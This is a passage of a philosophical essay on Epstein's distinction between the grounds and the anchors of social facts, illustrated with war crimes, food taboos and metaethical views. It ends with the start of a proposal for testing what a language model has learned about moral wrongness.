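The distinction is mostly just as useful in practice whether or not anchors are grounds. Either way, a judge has to find out what Mladić did and what the law of war crimes is. Hawley notes that, by Epstein's own account, the work on social groups in the second half of *The Ant Trap* doesn't depend on rejecting conjunctivism. In her abstract she recommends that he give up the distinction between two relations, which she considers "not crucial to his project".

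Hawley also thinks distinguishing the two roles helps with ethical questions, whether we call the outsiders' or members' attitudes that set up a status anchors or a second sort of ground. Members of a club may set up the conditions for membership themselves, or outsiders may impose a status on people who never agreed to it. In each case we can ask who has the status, who set it up, and whether they are the same people.

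The answer matters more in metaphysics. If Epstein is right, philosophers who want a complete explanation of a social fact need a second relation besides grounding, and they have to keep track of two contexts when they ask what is possible. Epstein admits that this requires strong evidence, since one relation would be simpler than two. He also thinks that natural kinds have anchors, namely the metaphysical reasons why *gold* and *electron* are real kinds with the conditions they have. A conjunctivist who objects that anchoring is an oddity invented for social ontology would therefore have to consider natural kinds as well.

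The dispute could matter to social scientists if it affected which comparisons they make. A researcher who wants to reduce war crimes wants fewer atrocities of the kind that our current rule picks out. She therefore has to keep that rule fixed while comparing what people would do with and without the Geneva Conventions in force. If she instead reasoned that there would be no war criminals without the Conventions, abolishing them would seem to achieve her aim. Both Epstein and Schaffer can recommend the right comparison, Epstein by telling her to keep the context of anchoring fixed and Schaffer by telling her to keep the same rule in the relation.

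## Keeping social kinds apart from the meanings of words

Schaffer's other way of reconciling conjunctivism with the Khan case is to suggest that the Geneva Conventions may have only settled what the words "war criminal" mean, and are no part of why Khan or anyone else is a war criminal. To judge this proposal, we need a distinction from the philosophy of language that closely resembles Epstein's own.

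### What a word means and what makes it mean that

*Descriptive semantics* is the study of what words and sentences mean. *Metasemantics*, which Epstein calls foundational semantics, is the study of what gives them those meanings.

Some philosophers hold that the meaning of the name "Plato" is simply the man Plato, while others think it means something like "the person who wrote the *Symposium* and taught Aristotle". These are rival answers in descriptive semantics. A separate question is what connects the name to that man and not to Socrates. One answer, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, is that people gave Plato the name more than two thousand years ago and speakers have passed it on ever since. Another is that the connection depends on what speakers now believe and how they communicate. These are answers in metasemantics, which concern what gives the name its meaning, not just how it acquired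 it.

The sentence "A cat is on a mat" can be true of a situation ten thousand years ago, before anyone spoke English, or of a world that never has any people. Whether it is true there depends only on the cats and mats there. We use the words with the meanings they have for us, so it doesn't matter that nobody there could understand them. If English speakers had used "cat" for dogs, the sentence would have had a different meaning, but dogs would still not have been cats.

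Epstein thinks social kinds work in the same way, so we can look for baristas in the Ottoman Empire by our own standards. The comparison makes universality easier to understand but gives little reason to accept it. Cats don't depend on English, so everyone expects there to be cats in worlds without English. But Epstein and conjunctivists like Hawley disagree about whether war criminals are equally independent of the laws of war.

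### Why the two distinctions are not the same

Epstein denies that the grounds of a social fact are a matter of what a word means, or that anchors are whatever gave the word its meaning. His reason is that many social kinds have no word. Social scientists often discover a pattern before naming it.

Even when a kind has a word, the word's meaning may tell us very little about the kind. On one widely held theory, the meaning of "screwdriver" is just that it refers to the kind *screwdriver*. That could be a complete account of the word and still leave open questions about grounds, such as whether a screwdriver needs a certain shape, or whether a butter knife becomes one when somebody turns a screw with it.

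The facts that set up a word can also differ from the facts that set up a kind. Facts about French speakers connect the word *tournevis* to screwdrivers, but having a French word and an English word for screwdrivers doesn't make them two kinds of tool. A kind can also exist without people thinking about it. In his 2025 book, Epstein discusses the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi's example of a recession. An economy can be in recession even if nobody in it has any attitude toward recessions, and so even if nobody has a word for them.

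### The definitions reply

Suppose an astronomer announces that she will call any planet with exactly three moons a "triad". A planet with three moons is then a triad even in a world without astronomers. It is a triad because it has three moons, and her announcement explains only why we use that word for it.

The *definitions reply* treats "war criminal" like "triad". On this view, the term has a *stipulative definition*, meaning that people decided what it would mean. Anyone who commits certain atrocities is then a war criminal by definition, even in a world without the Conventions. Epstein reports that David Chalmers also argued for this view in discussions with him and Schaffer, and that Kit Fine independently suggested a version of it in private.

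The reply accepts universality without needing a second relation. Epstein's argument works only if the anchors are part of the metaphysical explanation of why Khan is a war criminal. If they explain only what "war criminal" means, then Khan's order and its circumstances can fully explain why he is a war criminal, and grounding is the only relation involved. Unlike Schaffer's relations reply, this reply doesn't require a hidden relation between Khan and a rule in another world.

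John Locke already distinguished real kinds from kinds that we create by associating ideas with a word. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers argued about whether pencils and carburettors are like gold, whose nature people had to discover, or whether we define what they are. If we define a kind, we can typically know *a priori* (without investigating the world) what it takes to belong to it. This gives us a way to check the definitions reply. If it is right, the people who defined "war criminal" should not have needed any research to find out what a war criminal is.

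### What the Rome Statute defines

The obvious evidence for the reply is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established a permanent court for war crimes and other grave offences. In the edition from the International Criminal Court (2021), Article 8(2) looks like a stipulative definition, since it begins "For the purpose of this Statute, 'war crimes' means" and then lists 59 entries.

Epstein argues that Article 8(2) does not stipulate what war crimes are, because Article 21 requires the judges to use other sources of law too. He thinks the two articles would contradict each other if it did.

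That seems too strong, because Article 21 ranks the sources. Judges must first apply the Statute and two supporting documents. They apply treaties and the rules of international law "in the second place, where appropriate", and principles drawn from national laws only if those fail. Judges could follow this order while treating the list of war crimes as final, and might need other sources only for questions the list doesn't settle, such as whether to allow a defence that the Statute doesn't mention. Article 22 also requires them to interpret definitions of crimes strictly, not extend them by analogy, and resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. We would expect judges to treat a stipulated definition this way.

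Other parts of the Statute support Epstein better. The definition's opening words limit it to the purposes of the Statute. Under Article 10, the list does not restrict "existing or developing rules of international law" for other purposes, and under Article 22 an act can still be a crime in international law independently of the Statute. So the treaty leaves room for war crimes not on its list. The drafters also describe much of the list as serious violations of the laws and customs of armed conflict, so they were at least partly drawing on rules that already existed.

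The list has also changed. In 2010 the member states added the use of poison in non-international conflicts, and in 2017 they added laser weapons designed to blind people. But Article 3 of the Yugoslav tribunal's statute already included poisonous weapons, with no explicit restriction to international conflicts. In the text reproduced by Human Rights Watch, violations of the laws or customs of war "shall include, but not be limited to" the examples listed. Someone who stipulates what a word means doesn't normally give a list and add that it is incomplete.

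Several other documents also list war crimes. Each of the 1949 Geneva Conventions lists "grave breaches", as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains, and the United Kingdom reproduced the Rome Statute's list in its *International Criminal Court Act 2001*. For Epstein, Article 8(2) is only one of the many anchors of *war criminal*. Customs are another, and he points out that people may not know what these customs are until someone investigates them. If so, even the people who drafted the Statute may not have known everything that makes a person a war criminal, which is the best reason to doubt that the conditions are *a priori*.

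Lawyers can also complain that a statute leaves out something that custom makes a war crime, whereas the astronomer can't have left out any triads. *On Stipulation* argues that stipulations are always open to criticism and that other people can defeat them, but the natural criticism of "triad" is that nobody needs the word, not that its inventor was wrong about what triads are.

All this shows that nobody created the kind *war criminal* by stipulation, but nobody stipulated the meaning of "cat" either. A defender of the reply could say that treaties, customs and court decisions did no more than gradually give "war criminal" its meaning.

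### A taboo without a name

Epstein considers this broader version, on which it doesn't matter how people introduced the term. He suggests that it may fail for words introduced without a definition, because those words may need an existing kind to refer to. If we name a dance by pointing at some dancers, for instance, something must already make their steps instances of one dance and not just a series of movements. The anchors of the dance would then have been in place before we named it.

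Epstein's main answer is an example of a kind that had no name. Most Americans won't eat cats, dogs, certain rodents, most insects, some kinds of offal or human corpses. Epstein calls these "un-American food", but he says the category existed before he named it, and before anthropologists had the idea of a cultural taboo. To find out what belongs to it, an anthropologist would have to study what Americans do, believe and react to.

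Un-American food and unkosher food are very similar kinds, except that they have different members. Pigs are unkosher but not un-American, and certain grasshoppers are un-American but not unkosher. Epstein thinks that a world inhabited only by rats is full of both kinds of food, although it has never had any Jews or Americans. If kinds applied to such worlds only because we have words for them, the rats would have been unkosher all along but would not have been un-American until Epstein wrote his paper. Anthropologists who treated the two taboos alike would then have been badly mistaken about one of them.

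A defender of the reply doesn't have to accept this consequence. Cats existed before anyone had a word for them, planets with three moons existed before the astronomer invented "triad", and rats were always rats. The defender can say that "un-American food" is a new word for things that are rats, dogs, insects and so on, and that it applies to them in every world because of what Epstein decided it would mean. A taboo existed before the word did, but the taboo is a fact about Americans.

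But anyone who gives this reply must give up the claim that the practices only fix the meaning of a word. American eating habits set the boundaries of the taboo when there was no word for it. If Americans had been happy to eat rats, an anthropologist would have discovered a taboo with different boundaries. So the practices explain something besides language, and we have to decide what it is.

In his 2025 book, Epstein distinguishes kinds that "stick out" from arbitrary groupings. We could invent the category *schrestaurant*, which contains all restaurants, all cats and all silver salad forks. In one sense there is such a kind, but it doesn't stick out as *restaurant* does. Philosophers disagree about what sticking out amounts to. Some think a kind sticks out only if people have named or represented it, and others think it must exist in a stronger sense, or support explanations and predictions.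 The American taboo is a problem for the first group, at least if nobody had represented it as a single category, because it would still have been useful for predicting which dishes a restaurant in Ohio wouldn't serve.

On this picture, anchors make a kind stand out. That fits the taboo well, but the defender can reply that American practices may explain why the category matters without explaining why a rat belongs to it. Similarly, the Conventions might explain why *war criminal* is an important category, but not why Khan falls into it. Epstein would answer that an explanation of why Khan is a war criminal is incomplete if it leaves out what made those the conditions for being one. Whether we agree depends on how much we think such an explanation has to cover, and the taboo example doesn't settle that.

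### Passinsky's point about social construction

Epstein reports a different problem that Asya Passinsky has raised. Schaffer holds that a kind is socially constructed only if its anchors help to explain it metaphysically. On the definitions reply, anchors explain only what a word means. If the reply applies to races, genders and legal categories, then none of these is socially constructed. Schaffer is reluctant to accept this, so he doesn't currently think the definitions reply is his best option.

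This is a serious problem for Schaffer, but Chalmers and Fine could avoid it by rejecting his account of social construction, as Baysan already does for other reasons. They would then need an account that includes race and gender but leaves out prime numbers. It would not be enough to say that a kind is socially constructed if people created its definition, because people also created the definition of "prime number", and few would conclude that primes are a social construct.

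Passinsky's objection reflects a more general point. When people say that serfdom was socially constructed, they mean more than that someone chose what "serf" would mean. If medieval Europeans had started using "serf" for landowners, no peasant would have been freer. To abolish serfdom, people had to change the laws and customs about who could leave the land and who owed work to whom.

Words can still help to construct a kind in another way. Epstein discusses Haslanger's idea of *discursive* construction, which happens when something is the way it is largely because of what people say or think about it. For example, calling a child stupid for years might make her give up on school. The label influences her life, which is different from giving the word its meaning.

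### Four answers to one question

Someone might ask, "Why do you call that sandwich unkosher?" We could answer that it contains ham, that Jewish law forbids pork, that "unkosher" is the English word for such food, or that our grandmother taught us the word. All four answers could be true, but they explain different things.

It is especially easy to confuse what fixes a word's reference with what caused someone to learn the word. Suppose a child learns "unkosher" from being told not to eat bacon, and assumes the word means pork. If she then says that prawns aren't unkosher, she is wrong, because the word's reference doesn't depend on her lessons alone. Her lessons explain why she knows the word and why she makes this mistake.

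Anchors are also easy to confuse with the facts that fix a word's reference, because the same facts can play both roles. Rabbis' rulings may help to set the conditions for being unkosher, and they may also help to connect the word "unkosher" to those conditions, since speakers rely on rabbis to say what it covers. The roles still differ, because different facts about usage can connect different words, such as "unkosher" and the Yiddish *treif*, to the same dietary rules.

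The table shows what would happen if we changed each thing and kept the rest the same as far as possible.

| What we are asking about | Answer for "unkosher" | What a change would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds of the fact that this sandwich is unkosher | It contains ham, which comes from a pig | With a kosher filling and bread, the sandwich could be kosher |
| Anchors of the kind | Perhaps rabbis' decisions, the community's practices and beliefs, God's command, or several of these | If they had always allowed pork, they would have set up a kind with different conditions |
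| What fixes the word's reference | English speakers use "unkosher" for food that Jewish dietary law forbids | If they had used it for stale food, "Ham is unkosher" would mean something else, but Jewish law would still forbid ham |
| What causes a person to learn the word | A grandmother's warning, a conversation with a waiter or a label on a packet | Without it, that person might not know the word, but the sandwich would still be unkosher |

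## Applying the distinction to moral facts

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people set up morality the way they set up dietary rules and the laws of war. *The Ant Trap* deals only with social facts, but Epstein says he limited its scope to keep the topic focused and that the distinction between grounds and anchors is quite general. Chilovi points out that legal, social and moral facts raise structurally similar questions about the role of rules, although a solution that works for one may not work for the others.

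### Six accounts of one cruel act

Suppose a man beats his dog for fun. Most people would say this was wrong because it caused the dog severe pain and the man did it only to amuse himself. If so, these facts ground the fact that the beating was wrong. A *moral principle*, a general statement of which features of acts make them right or wrong, takes the place of the frame principle. Here the principle might be that causing an animal severe pain for amusement makes an act wrong. The anchors, if there are any, are the facts that make this principle hold.

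*Metaethics* is the study of what moral facts are, if there are any, and what we are doing when we make moral judgements. Its main positions would fill the three slots roughly as follows.

| Position | Grounds | Moral principle | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism: moral facts don't depend on our opinions, and are like the facts that scientists study | The dog's pain and the man's motive | Hurting animals for fun makes an act wrong | Natural facts that make *wrong* a real kind |
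| Non-naturalist realism: moral facts don't depend on our opinions, and are unlike the facts that scientists study | The same | The same | None, or something non-natural |
| Constructivism: moral truths are what people would accept from a suitable standpoint | The same | The same | The fact that people would accept the principle from that standpoint |
| Relativism: moral truths depend on the standards of a community | The same | The same, if our community has this standard | The community's customs and attitudes |
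| Expressivism: moral judgements express attitudes | The same | The same | None, because attitudes explain our judging the act wrong, not its being wrong |
| Error theory: moral judgements try to state moral facts, but there aren't any | None, because the beating wasn't wrong | None that is true | None |

People who hold any of the first five positions can agree completely about why the beating was wrong and differ only about what, if anything, anchors the principle. People can also agree about anchors and disagree about grounds. A utilitarian and a Kantian might both think that moral principles have no anchors, but the utilitarian might say that only the pain made the beating wrong, and the Kantian that the motive did too.

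Constructivists and relativists can treat people's attitudes as grounds of moral facts rather than as anchors. In *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, Berker takes constructivism to be a claim about grounds, for instance that moral facts hold in virtue of facts about our attitudes. A relativist about grounds thinks the beating was wrong partly because people disapprove of such things. A relativist about anchors can say that it was wrong because it hurt the dog, and that people's disapproval only explains why hurting a dog makes an act wrong.

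Expressivists are the hardest to place. Berker notes that most of them now think they are entitled to talk about moral facts, so they can say that the pain made the beating wrong. But an expressivist who said that our attitudes *anchor* the principle would become a relativist. If someone asks an expressivist what makes this the principle, she will probably take this as a request for moral reasons and talk about what pain is like for dogs.

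Error theorists accept that the pain was real but deny that it made anything wrong. They can still accept that people have set up a kind of act that their customs forbid, and that an anthropologist could study it as she might study a food taboo. But they deny that we mean an act belongs to this kind when we call it wrong.

### Anchors that nobody made

On Epstein's view, natural kinds such as *gold* have anchors too. A lump of metal is gold if its atoms have 79 protons. Perhaps this is the condition because the number of protons explains so much of the metal's behavior. People named gold, but they didn't bring about that connection between its protons and its behavior. So a kind can have anchors without being made by people, and a realist can think that morality has anchors.

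The philosopher Richard Boyd defended a realism of this sort. He suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, and that these things tend to support one another. On this view, the way they support one another is presumably what anchors *good*. This is largely a fact about people, but people didn't decide it. For example, nobody decided that people who cooperate would be more likely to become friends.

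The table also suggests that naturalists and non-naturalists may agree about what grounds the wrongness of acts like the beating. Berker defines naturalism as the view that natural facts fully ground every normative fact (a fact about what is right, good or reasonable), and non-naturalism as the view that some normative facts have no grounds at all. But he points out that a non-naturalist could accept that natural facts fully ground an act's wrongness, while holding that the fact *that they ground it* is itself normative and isn't grounded in natural facts. The two sides would then disagree about why pain makes acts wrong, which is very close to disagreeing about anchors.

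Berker thinks that if we look this hard for an unexplained normative fact, almost every current view except nihilism turns out to be non-naturalist. Fogal and Risberg, in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, think we can avoid this result by distinguishing why something is wrong from what it is to be wrong. Even if we can always explain why a particular act was wrong, it is a further question whether we can explain what wrongness is, and they think this is the question naturalists and non-naturalists disagree about.

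### Whether moral principles help to make acts wrong

Many philosophers, especially non-naturalists, think that the principle both states what makes acts wrong and is part of what makes them wrong. On their view, the pain, the motive and the principle together fully ground the beating's wrongness. This is the moral version of the view that a voting law helps to ground Esther's right to vote.

The argument from the voting age doesn't carry over easily to moral facts, though. It depends on possible worlds with different voting laws, but most philosophers think the basic moral principles could not have been different. If they are right, there is no world where the man hurts his dog for fun and does nothing wrong, so the pain and the motive could fully ground the wrongness by themselves.

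Berker argues that principles are never among the grounds of particular moral facts. His main example is the utilitarian principle that an act is required if and only if it maximizes happiness. We can read this principle with or without a "because".

Suppose the principle is that acts are required *because* they maximize happiness. Berker thinks this has to mean "fully because", since a moral principle is supposed to state everything needed to make an act required. But then the fact that an act maximizes happiness is enough by itself to make it required, and the principle adds nothing. Epstein's regress argument against conjunctivism begins from the same problem.

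Suppose instead that the principle says only that, necessarily, acts are required if and only if they maximize happiness. Then it is hard to see how it could help explain anything. Necessarily, if a ball is red and round, it is red, but nobody would use this truth to explain why a ball is red by saying that it is red and round. In *An Application in Metaethics* (2021), a class handout, Berker also points out that we could just as well use the principle in reverse, explaining why an act maximizes happiness by saying that it is required, which is absurd.

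Berker concludes that moral principles at most summarize the explanations of particular moral facts. On his view, each cruel act is wrong because of its own features, and the principle that cruelty is wrong adds nothing to that explanation.

Fogal and Risberg object that a summary of particular cases can't explain why similar cases are morally alike. Suppose Matti is a good person, and certain of his natural properties fully ground his being good. If full grounds necessitate what they ground, Matti is good in every world where he has those properties. But it doesn't follow that Folke, who has exactly the same properties, is good. Yet we are sure that he must be. Berker's principle implies this, but if the principle holds only because of the particular cases, it can't explain why they agree. Fogal and Risberg therefore think that a moral explanation has three parts: a natural fact, a moral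 principle and the moral fact they explain. They compare principles to causal laws, which help to explain effects without being causes.

This seems to me the best objection to Berker's view, but it doesn't show that principles are grounds. Anchors would also explain the agreement between the cases, because they set up a general condition. The Bureau's bills are all dollars for the same reason, and Epstein can explain this without counting the rule as a ground of each bill's being a dollar.

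We can also answer Berker by saying that "because" stands for more than one relation. Kit Fine distinguishes *metaphysical* grounding, as when a ball is coloured because it is red, from *normative* grounding, as when an act is wrong because it is cruel. He thinks we can't define either in terms of the other. David Enoch uses a similar distinction in *How Principles Ground* (2019). On his view, the dog's pain and the man's motive fully ground the wrongness in the moral sense, which is what the principle states. The full metaphysical grounds also include the principle, so it is not redundant.

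Berker replies that if the two relations are unrelated, it is a mystery why a principle about one should help to ground anything in the other sense. He compares them to biological and academic descent, where facts about who supervised whose doctorate don't make anyone somebody's biological grandchild. Enoch answers that the link lies in the nature of moral grounding: whenever natural facts and a principle together metaphysically ground a moral fact, the natural facts alone fully ground it in the moral sense. Berker objects that this takes for granted what needed explaining, which is how the principle could be a metaphysical ground at all.

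Berker (2018) also argues that there is only one grounding relation. One reason to agree is that we readily combine the supposedly different kinds. Suppose a beating was cruel because it caused pain for fun, and wrong because it was cruel. It seems to follow that it was wrong because it caused pain for fun, even though the first "because" would be metaphysical and the second normative if there were separate kinds of grounding.

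Gideon Rosen keeps principles among the grounds by stating them without the "because" and restricting which generalizations count as moral laws. On one of his proposals, the nature of wrongness determines which features *could* make acts wrong, and a true generalization is a law only if it cites one of those features. Berker gives a counterexample. Suppose killing is always wrong, and some people mistakenly think it is wrong only when it isn't necessary to save one's own life. Being a killing and being an unnecessary killing both seem to be features that could make an act wrong. If all killings are wrong, then all unnecessary killings are wrong too, so both generalizations are laws. It follows that when Gertrude kills Hugo unnecessarily, her act is wrong partly because it was unnecessary, even though the people who thought this mattered were mistaken.

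Rosen's other proposal is roughly that laws are the *basic* generalizations, meaning those that don't hold because of any others. Berker objects that "whatever is wrong and blameworthy is wrong" doesn't seem to hold because of any other moral generalization either, so this trivial truth would count as a law.

Rosen also thinks that moral laws are only *normatively* necessary, which is weaker than holding in every possible world. The argument from the voting age then applies again, because there could be a world where the man beats his dog in just the same way but the moral laws don't make it wrong. Fogal and Risberg consider this a drawback, since most philosophers think that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some natural respect.

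A principle could also refer to itself, so that an act is wrong because it is cruel and because of *this very principle*. Berker thinks such a principle would never lead back to anything independent of itself. deRosset (2025), in *Legal Grounds*, replies that this kind of self-reference is familiar in legal practice, and then extends the solution to morality. He starts from law because he thinks Berker's view is clearly wrong there. If Joe drove down a street at 80 mph, this was surely illegal partly because the law forbids it.

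The moral case is less clear. "It was illegal because the law forbids it" sounds right, but "it was wrong because a moral principle forbids it" seems to leave out what was done to the dog. Van Doorn, in *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths*, discusses the related worry that non-naturalists have to say that some acts are wrong because of a special piece of ontology. *Moral laws and moral worth* raises a similar problem about motives. We usually think less of someone who does the right thing only because it is right than of someone who cares about the features that make it right. But if the moral law is itself one of the things that make acts right, it is harder to see why caring about it should be less admirable. According to the paper, this is less of a problem for the view that laws explain why natural facts ground moral ones, which gives laws a role much closer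 to that of anchors.

### If everyone approved of cruelty

People who think morality is a human creation often face this objection: "If everyone approved of beating dogs for fun, it would still be wrong. So its wrongness doesn't depend on what people approve of."

The objection works against the view that disapproval is one of the grounds of wrongness. If the beating is wrong partly because people disapprove of it, then it isn't wrong in a world where nobody does. But the objection doesn't refute the view that our attitudes are anchors, at least if Epstein is right that a social kind can have members where its anchors are missing. On his view, Genghis Khan can be a war criminal in a world that never has any laws of war. Similarly, our attitudes could set up the conditions for being wrong, and a beating could meet those conditions in a world where everybody enjoys watching it.

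To tell relativists about anchors from realists, we have to change the attitudes in the context of anchoring.

| View | Keep our anchors and imagine a world where everyone approves. Is the beating wrong there? | Let that world's attitudes replace ours. Would the principle be different? |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval is a ground | No | No, but the beating wouldn't meet its conditions |
| Disapproval is an anchor | Yes | Yes |
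| Realism | Yes | No |

The relativist's "yes" in the middle column depends on wrongness being like *war criminal*. If wrongness is more like the right to vote, it may not extend to worlds with different customs. The "yes" also depends on the dispute over conjunctivism. Schaffer can give the same answer as Epstein by saying that the beating is wrong relative to our rule. Hawley's sort of conjunctivist denies that a social kind can have members where its anchors are missing. She therefore can't give that answer about a morality that people set up, and on her view the original objection still stands.

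The objector may also say she meant something stronger, that people who approved of the beating would be *mistaken* and not just condemned by our standards. A relativist about anchors can say that these people are mistaken about what we call wrong, but has to add that we are equally mistaken about what they call wrong.

Reformers make this harder to accept. If a society's present attitudes anchor its morality, then the only person in a slave-owning society who thinks slavery is wrong is mistaken by that society's standards. We get this result without imagining another world. A relativist could reply that the anchors include more than current opinion. Perhaps the society also has a longstanding practice of condemning unjustified suffering, and the reformer has noticed what this practice implies. That reply helps only in societies that have such a practice. Constructivists can more easily allow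 that the reformer is right, because what people would accept from a suitable standpoint can be very different from what they accept now.

### Theories tied to our actual attitudes

Some theories of value reach the same answer about cruelty in a different way. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) describes a *response-dependent* account of wrongness as one that identifies wrongness with a disposition to produce certain responses in certain beings under certain conditions. Lewis gives a similar account of value in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989). Roughly, a thing of the right sort is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He says this raises questions, including who "we" are.

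On a simple account of this sort, if we had all been disposed to approve of cruelty, cruelty would have been fine. Defenders can avoid this result by adding the word "actual", which philosophers call *rigidifying* the account. An act is then wrong, in any world, if our *actual* dispositions are to disapprove of such acts. This has much the same effect as keeping the context of anchoring fixed, except that our dispositions remain among the conditions for an act to be wrong. In Epstein's account, by contrast, anchors help to set the conditions but are not part of them.

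Lewis doubted that this device removes the worry and thought it only makes the worry harder to express. We might have been disposed to value something awful while still using the word "value" just as we do now. We would then have said, truly, that the awful thing was a value.

The same point applies to anchors. Suppose our attitudes anchor what is wrong. If we had all approved of cruelty, "cruelty isn't wrong" would have been true as we would then have meant it. Epstein's framework lets us describe this easily, as a change in the context of anchoring. But that description won't reassure anyone who is troubled by the thought that morality depends on our attitudes.

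Tim Henning thinks that realists can accept this kind of dependence. According to an abstract quoted in *Moral Judgments, 2Dism, and Attitudinal Commitments* (2011), he holds that moral terms pick out the same objective properties when we consider what might have happened, but different ones, depending on our attitudes, when we consider different ways the actual world might turn out to be. Whether this view still counts as realism depends on which kind of independence realists wanted.

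Tying value to our actual attitudes may also have a drawback. López de Sa (2006) argues that realism about value, including the version that appeals to dispositions, can't account for *internalism*, roughly the idea that values are necessarily connected to what moves people. In the world where everyone enjoys cruelty, for example, our actual dispositions would make cruelty bad, but people there might have no inclination to avoid it.

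Part of the worry may be about authority. In *Robust Normativity, Morality, and Legal Positivism*, Plunkett (2019) distinguishes what we morally should do from what we *really* should do, all things considered. Chess and fashion also have standards for what we should do, but we can ignore them if we have no reason to care. If customs anchor morality, someone could ask why she should care about it any more than about fashion. Realists can face this question too. Plunkett points out that some philosophers, including the realists Boyd and Peter Railton, think it is contingent whether morality gives us reasons to act.

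A better objection to anchoring morality in customs is about how we find out what is wrong. If customs anchor a food taboo, an anthropologist can discover its boundaries by fieldwork. McPherson (2016), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism, Rationalism, and Non-Fundamental Epistemology*, thinks that such research could in principle settle many questions about law and politeness, but that morality seems different. If a newspaper announced that moral theorists had discovered when abortion is permissible, we would probably think the journalist had made a mistake.

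McPherson mainly discusses a related problem for naturalist realists. They say that moral facts are like the ones scientists study, but we seem to investigate basic moral principles largely by reasoning. He thinks they can solve this problem. Constructivists may also have an answer, since working out what people would accept under ideal conditions could take a lot of reasoning. The objection is hardest to answer for someone who thinks existing customs settle everything.

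### What makes "wrong" refer to wrongness

Besides his theory of goodness, Boyd had a *causal regulation* theory of moral words, on which a word refers to the kind that regulates how people use it. Roughly, this is the kind whose effects on speakers tend, over time, to make what they say with the word approximately true of that kind. "Gold" refers to gold because contact with gold has gradually corrected what we say about it. Boyd thought "good" refers to goodness in the same way, because people learn from experience what satisfies human needs.

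This theory is about what fixes the reference of "good", whereas the way friendship, cooperation and the rest support one another would anchor the kind. Either theory could be false while the other is true. For example, there might be a cluster of the sort Boyd described even if "good" refers to something else.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised the best-known objection to the theory of reference. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different liquid fills its lakes and rivers. The people there call this liquid "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to that liquid and ours refers to H2O, so they wouldn't be disagreeing with us if they said "Water isn't H2O".

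Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "wrong" much as we do, to guide their actions and to criticize each other, but where different properties regulate the words. They suppose that on Earth these properties have to do with the consequences of acts, while on Moral Twin Earth they have to do with duties that hold whatever the consequences. The difference might exist because people there feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. If Boyd's theory is right, "wrong" refers to different properties on the two planets, so when we say that breaking a certain promise isn't wrong and they say that it is, we aren't contradicting each other, even though it seems that we really disagree.

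Holland (2001), in *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*, applies the Moral Twin Earth example to theories like Lewis's. It might apply to them because, if the people on Moral Twin Earth have different dispositions from ours and each group's word picks out what its own members are disposed to value, the two groups again seem to be talking about different things.

Philosophers have defended Boyd's approach in several ways. David Copp argued that we could reasonably translate their word as "wrong" even if it doesn't refer to exactly the same property. Janice Dowell argued that our intuitions about what words would mean in an imaginary language are poor evidence about meaning, because competent English speakers have no special insight into languages that nobody speaks. Others say that the two groups disagree about what to do rather than about which property an act has, since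 two people can disagree about whether to keep a promise even if they share no moral words.

Another reply is that some properties are better candidates for reference than others, because they mark real divisions in the world. Philosophers call these properties *reference magnets*. If one moral property is a strong enough magnet, people on both planets could be referring to it, even though they use the word differently. This fits well with what McPherson calls "joint-carving moral realism".

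Epstein also says that the kind *war criminal* is a reference magnet for the term "war criminal", so people can refer to the kind even if a treaty defines it imperfectly. But on his account, customs, treaties and court decisions helped set up that kind. If customs anchor moral kinds too, each planet would presumably have its own kind as a magnet, and nothing would pull the two planets' words toward the same property. So a realist can explain the disagreement by saying that both groups are talking about one kind that neither made, while a relativist about anchors would probably have to say that it is a disagreement about what to do.

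## Designing a test of what a text-trained model has learned

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. The collection includes news reports about cruelty, advice columns, scripture, philosophy and court judgments, and a model trained on it can output the statement that beating a dog for fun is wrong. The model might have learned to track the grounds, which are the features of the beating that make it wrong, or the anchors, which on some views are people's customs and attitudes.

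Asking what a model has "latched on to" could mean three things. It could mean asking where the model's ability came from, which is easy to answer but not very informative, because everything the model read is a trace of what people do and say. It could mean asking what the model's verdicts depend on, that is, which facts in a story we would have to change to get a different answer. Or it could mean asking what the model represents, such as whether it has separate internal states for an act being cruel and for people disapproving of it. An experimenter who only asks the model questions can measure dependence directly, but has to infer what the model represents.

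### Four hypotheses

Let's say that a model *tracks* something if its verdicts change when that thing changes and everything else stays the same. There are then at least four hypotheses about a model that calls the beating wrong:

- *Features*: it tracks features of acts that make them wrong, such as the dog's pain and the man's motive.
- *Condemnation*: it tracks what a community condemns.
- *Both*: it represents the features and the condemnation and can tell them apart.
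- *Usage*: it tracks only how people use moral words, such as which other words tend to appear near "wrong".

A learner can pick up grounding conditions from traces of a practice without representing the practice. Suppose a child learns what is unkosher only from her grandmother's warnings about bacon, prawns and cheeseburgers. If she works out the pattern, she can sort unfamiliar dishes correctly without having heard of rabbis or wondered who made the rules. This is a reason not to treat the features and condemnation hypotheses as the grounds answer and the anchors answer, and look for evidence that favours one over the other.

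A model can track condemnation without tracking anchors. It might treat the neighbours' disapproval as a ground, one of the things that make an act wrong. To treat disapproval as an anchor, the model would have to connect it with the conditions for being wrong, rather than with the verdict on each act.

Epstein counts treaties and court decisions among the anchors of *war criminal*, and models have presumably been trained on many of them. But a model could learn the conditions for being a war criminal from the Rome Statute in the same way that it learns them from an encyclopedia article about the statute. To test whether it treats the two texts differently, we could ask it what would follow from a change in each. If an encyclopedia had left out the use of poison by mistake, nobody's status as a war criminal would be different. If states had left it out of every treaty, and armies had always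 used poison without objection, the conditions for being a war criminal might have been different. A model that gives both answers has learned something about anchors as well as grounds.

It makes sense to try this test on law or dietary rules before morality, because people broadly agree about what sort of thing anchors a statute or a food taboo. With morality, we would not know which answer to count as correct.

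### Whether the model's words refer to anything

Some philosophers and linguists might object that if a model's words don't refer to anything, it can't have learned anything about wrongness, which leaves only the usage hypothesis.

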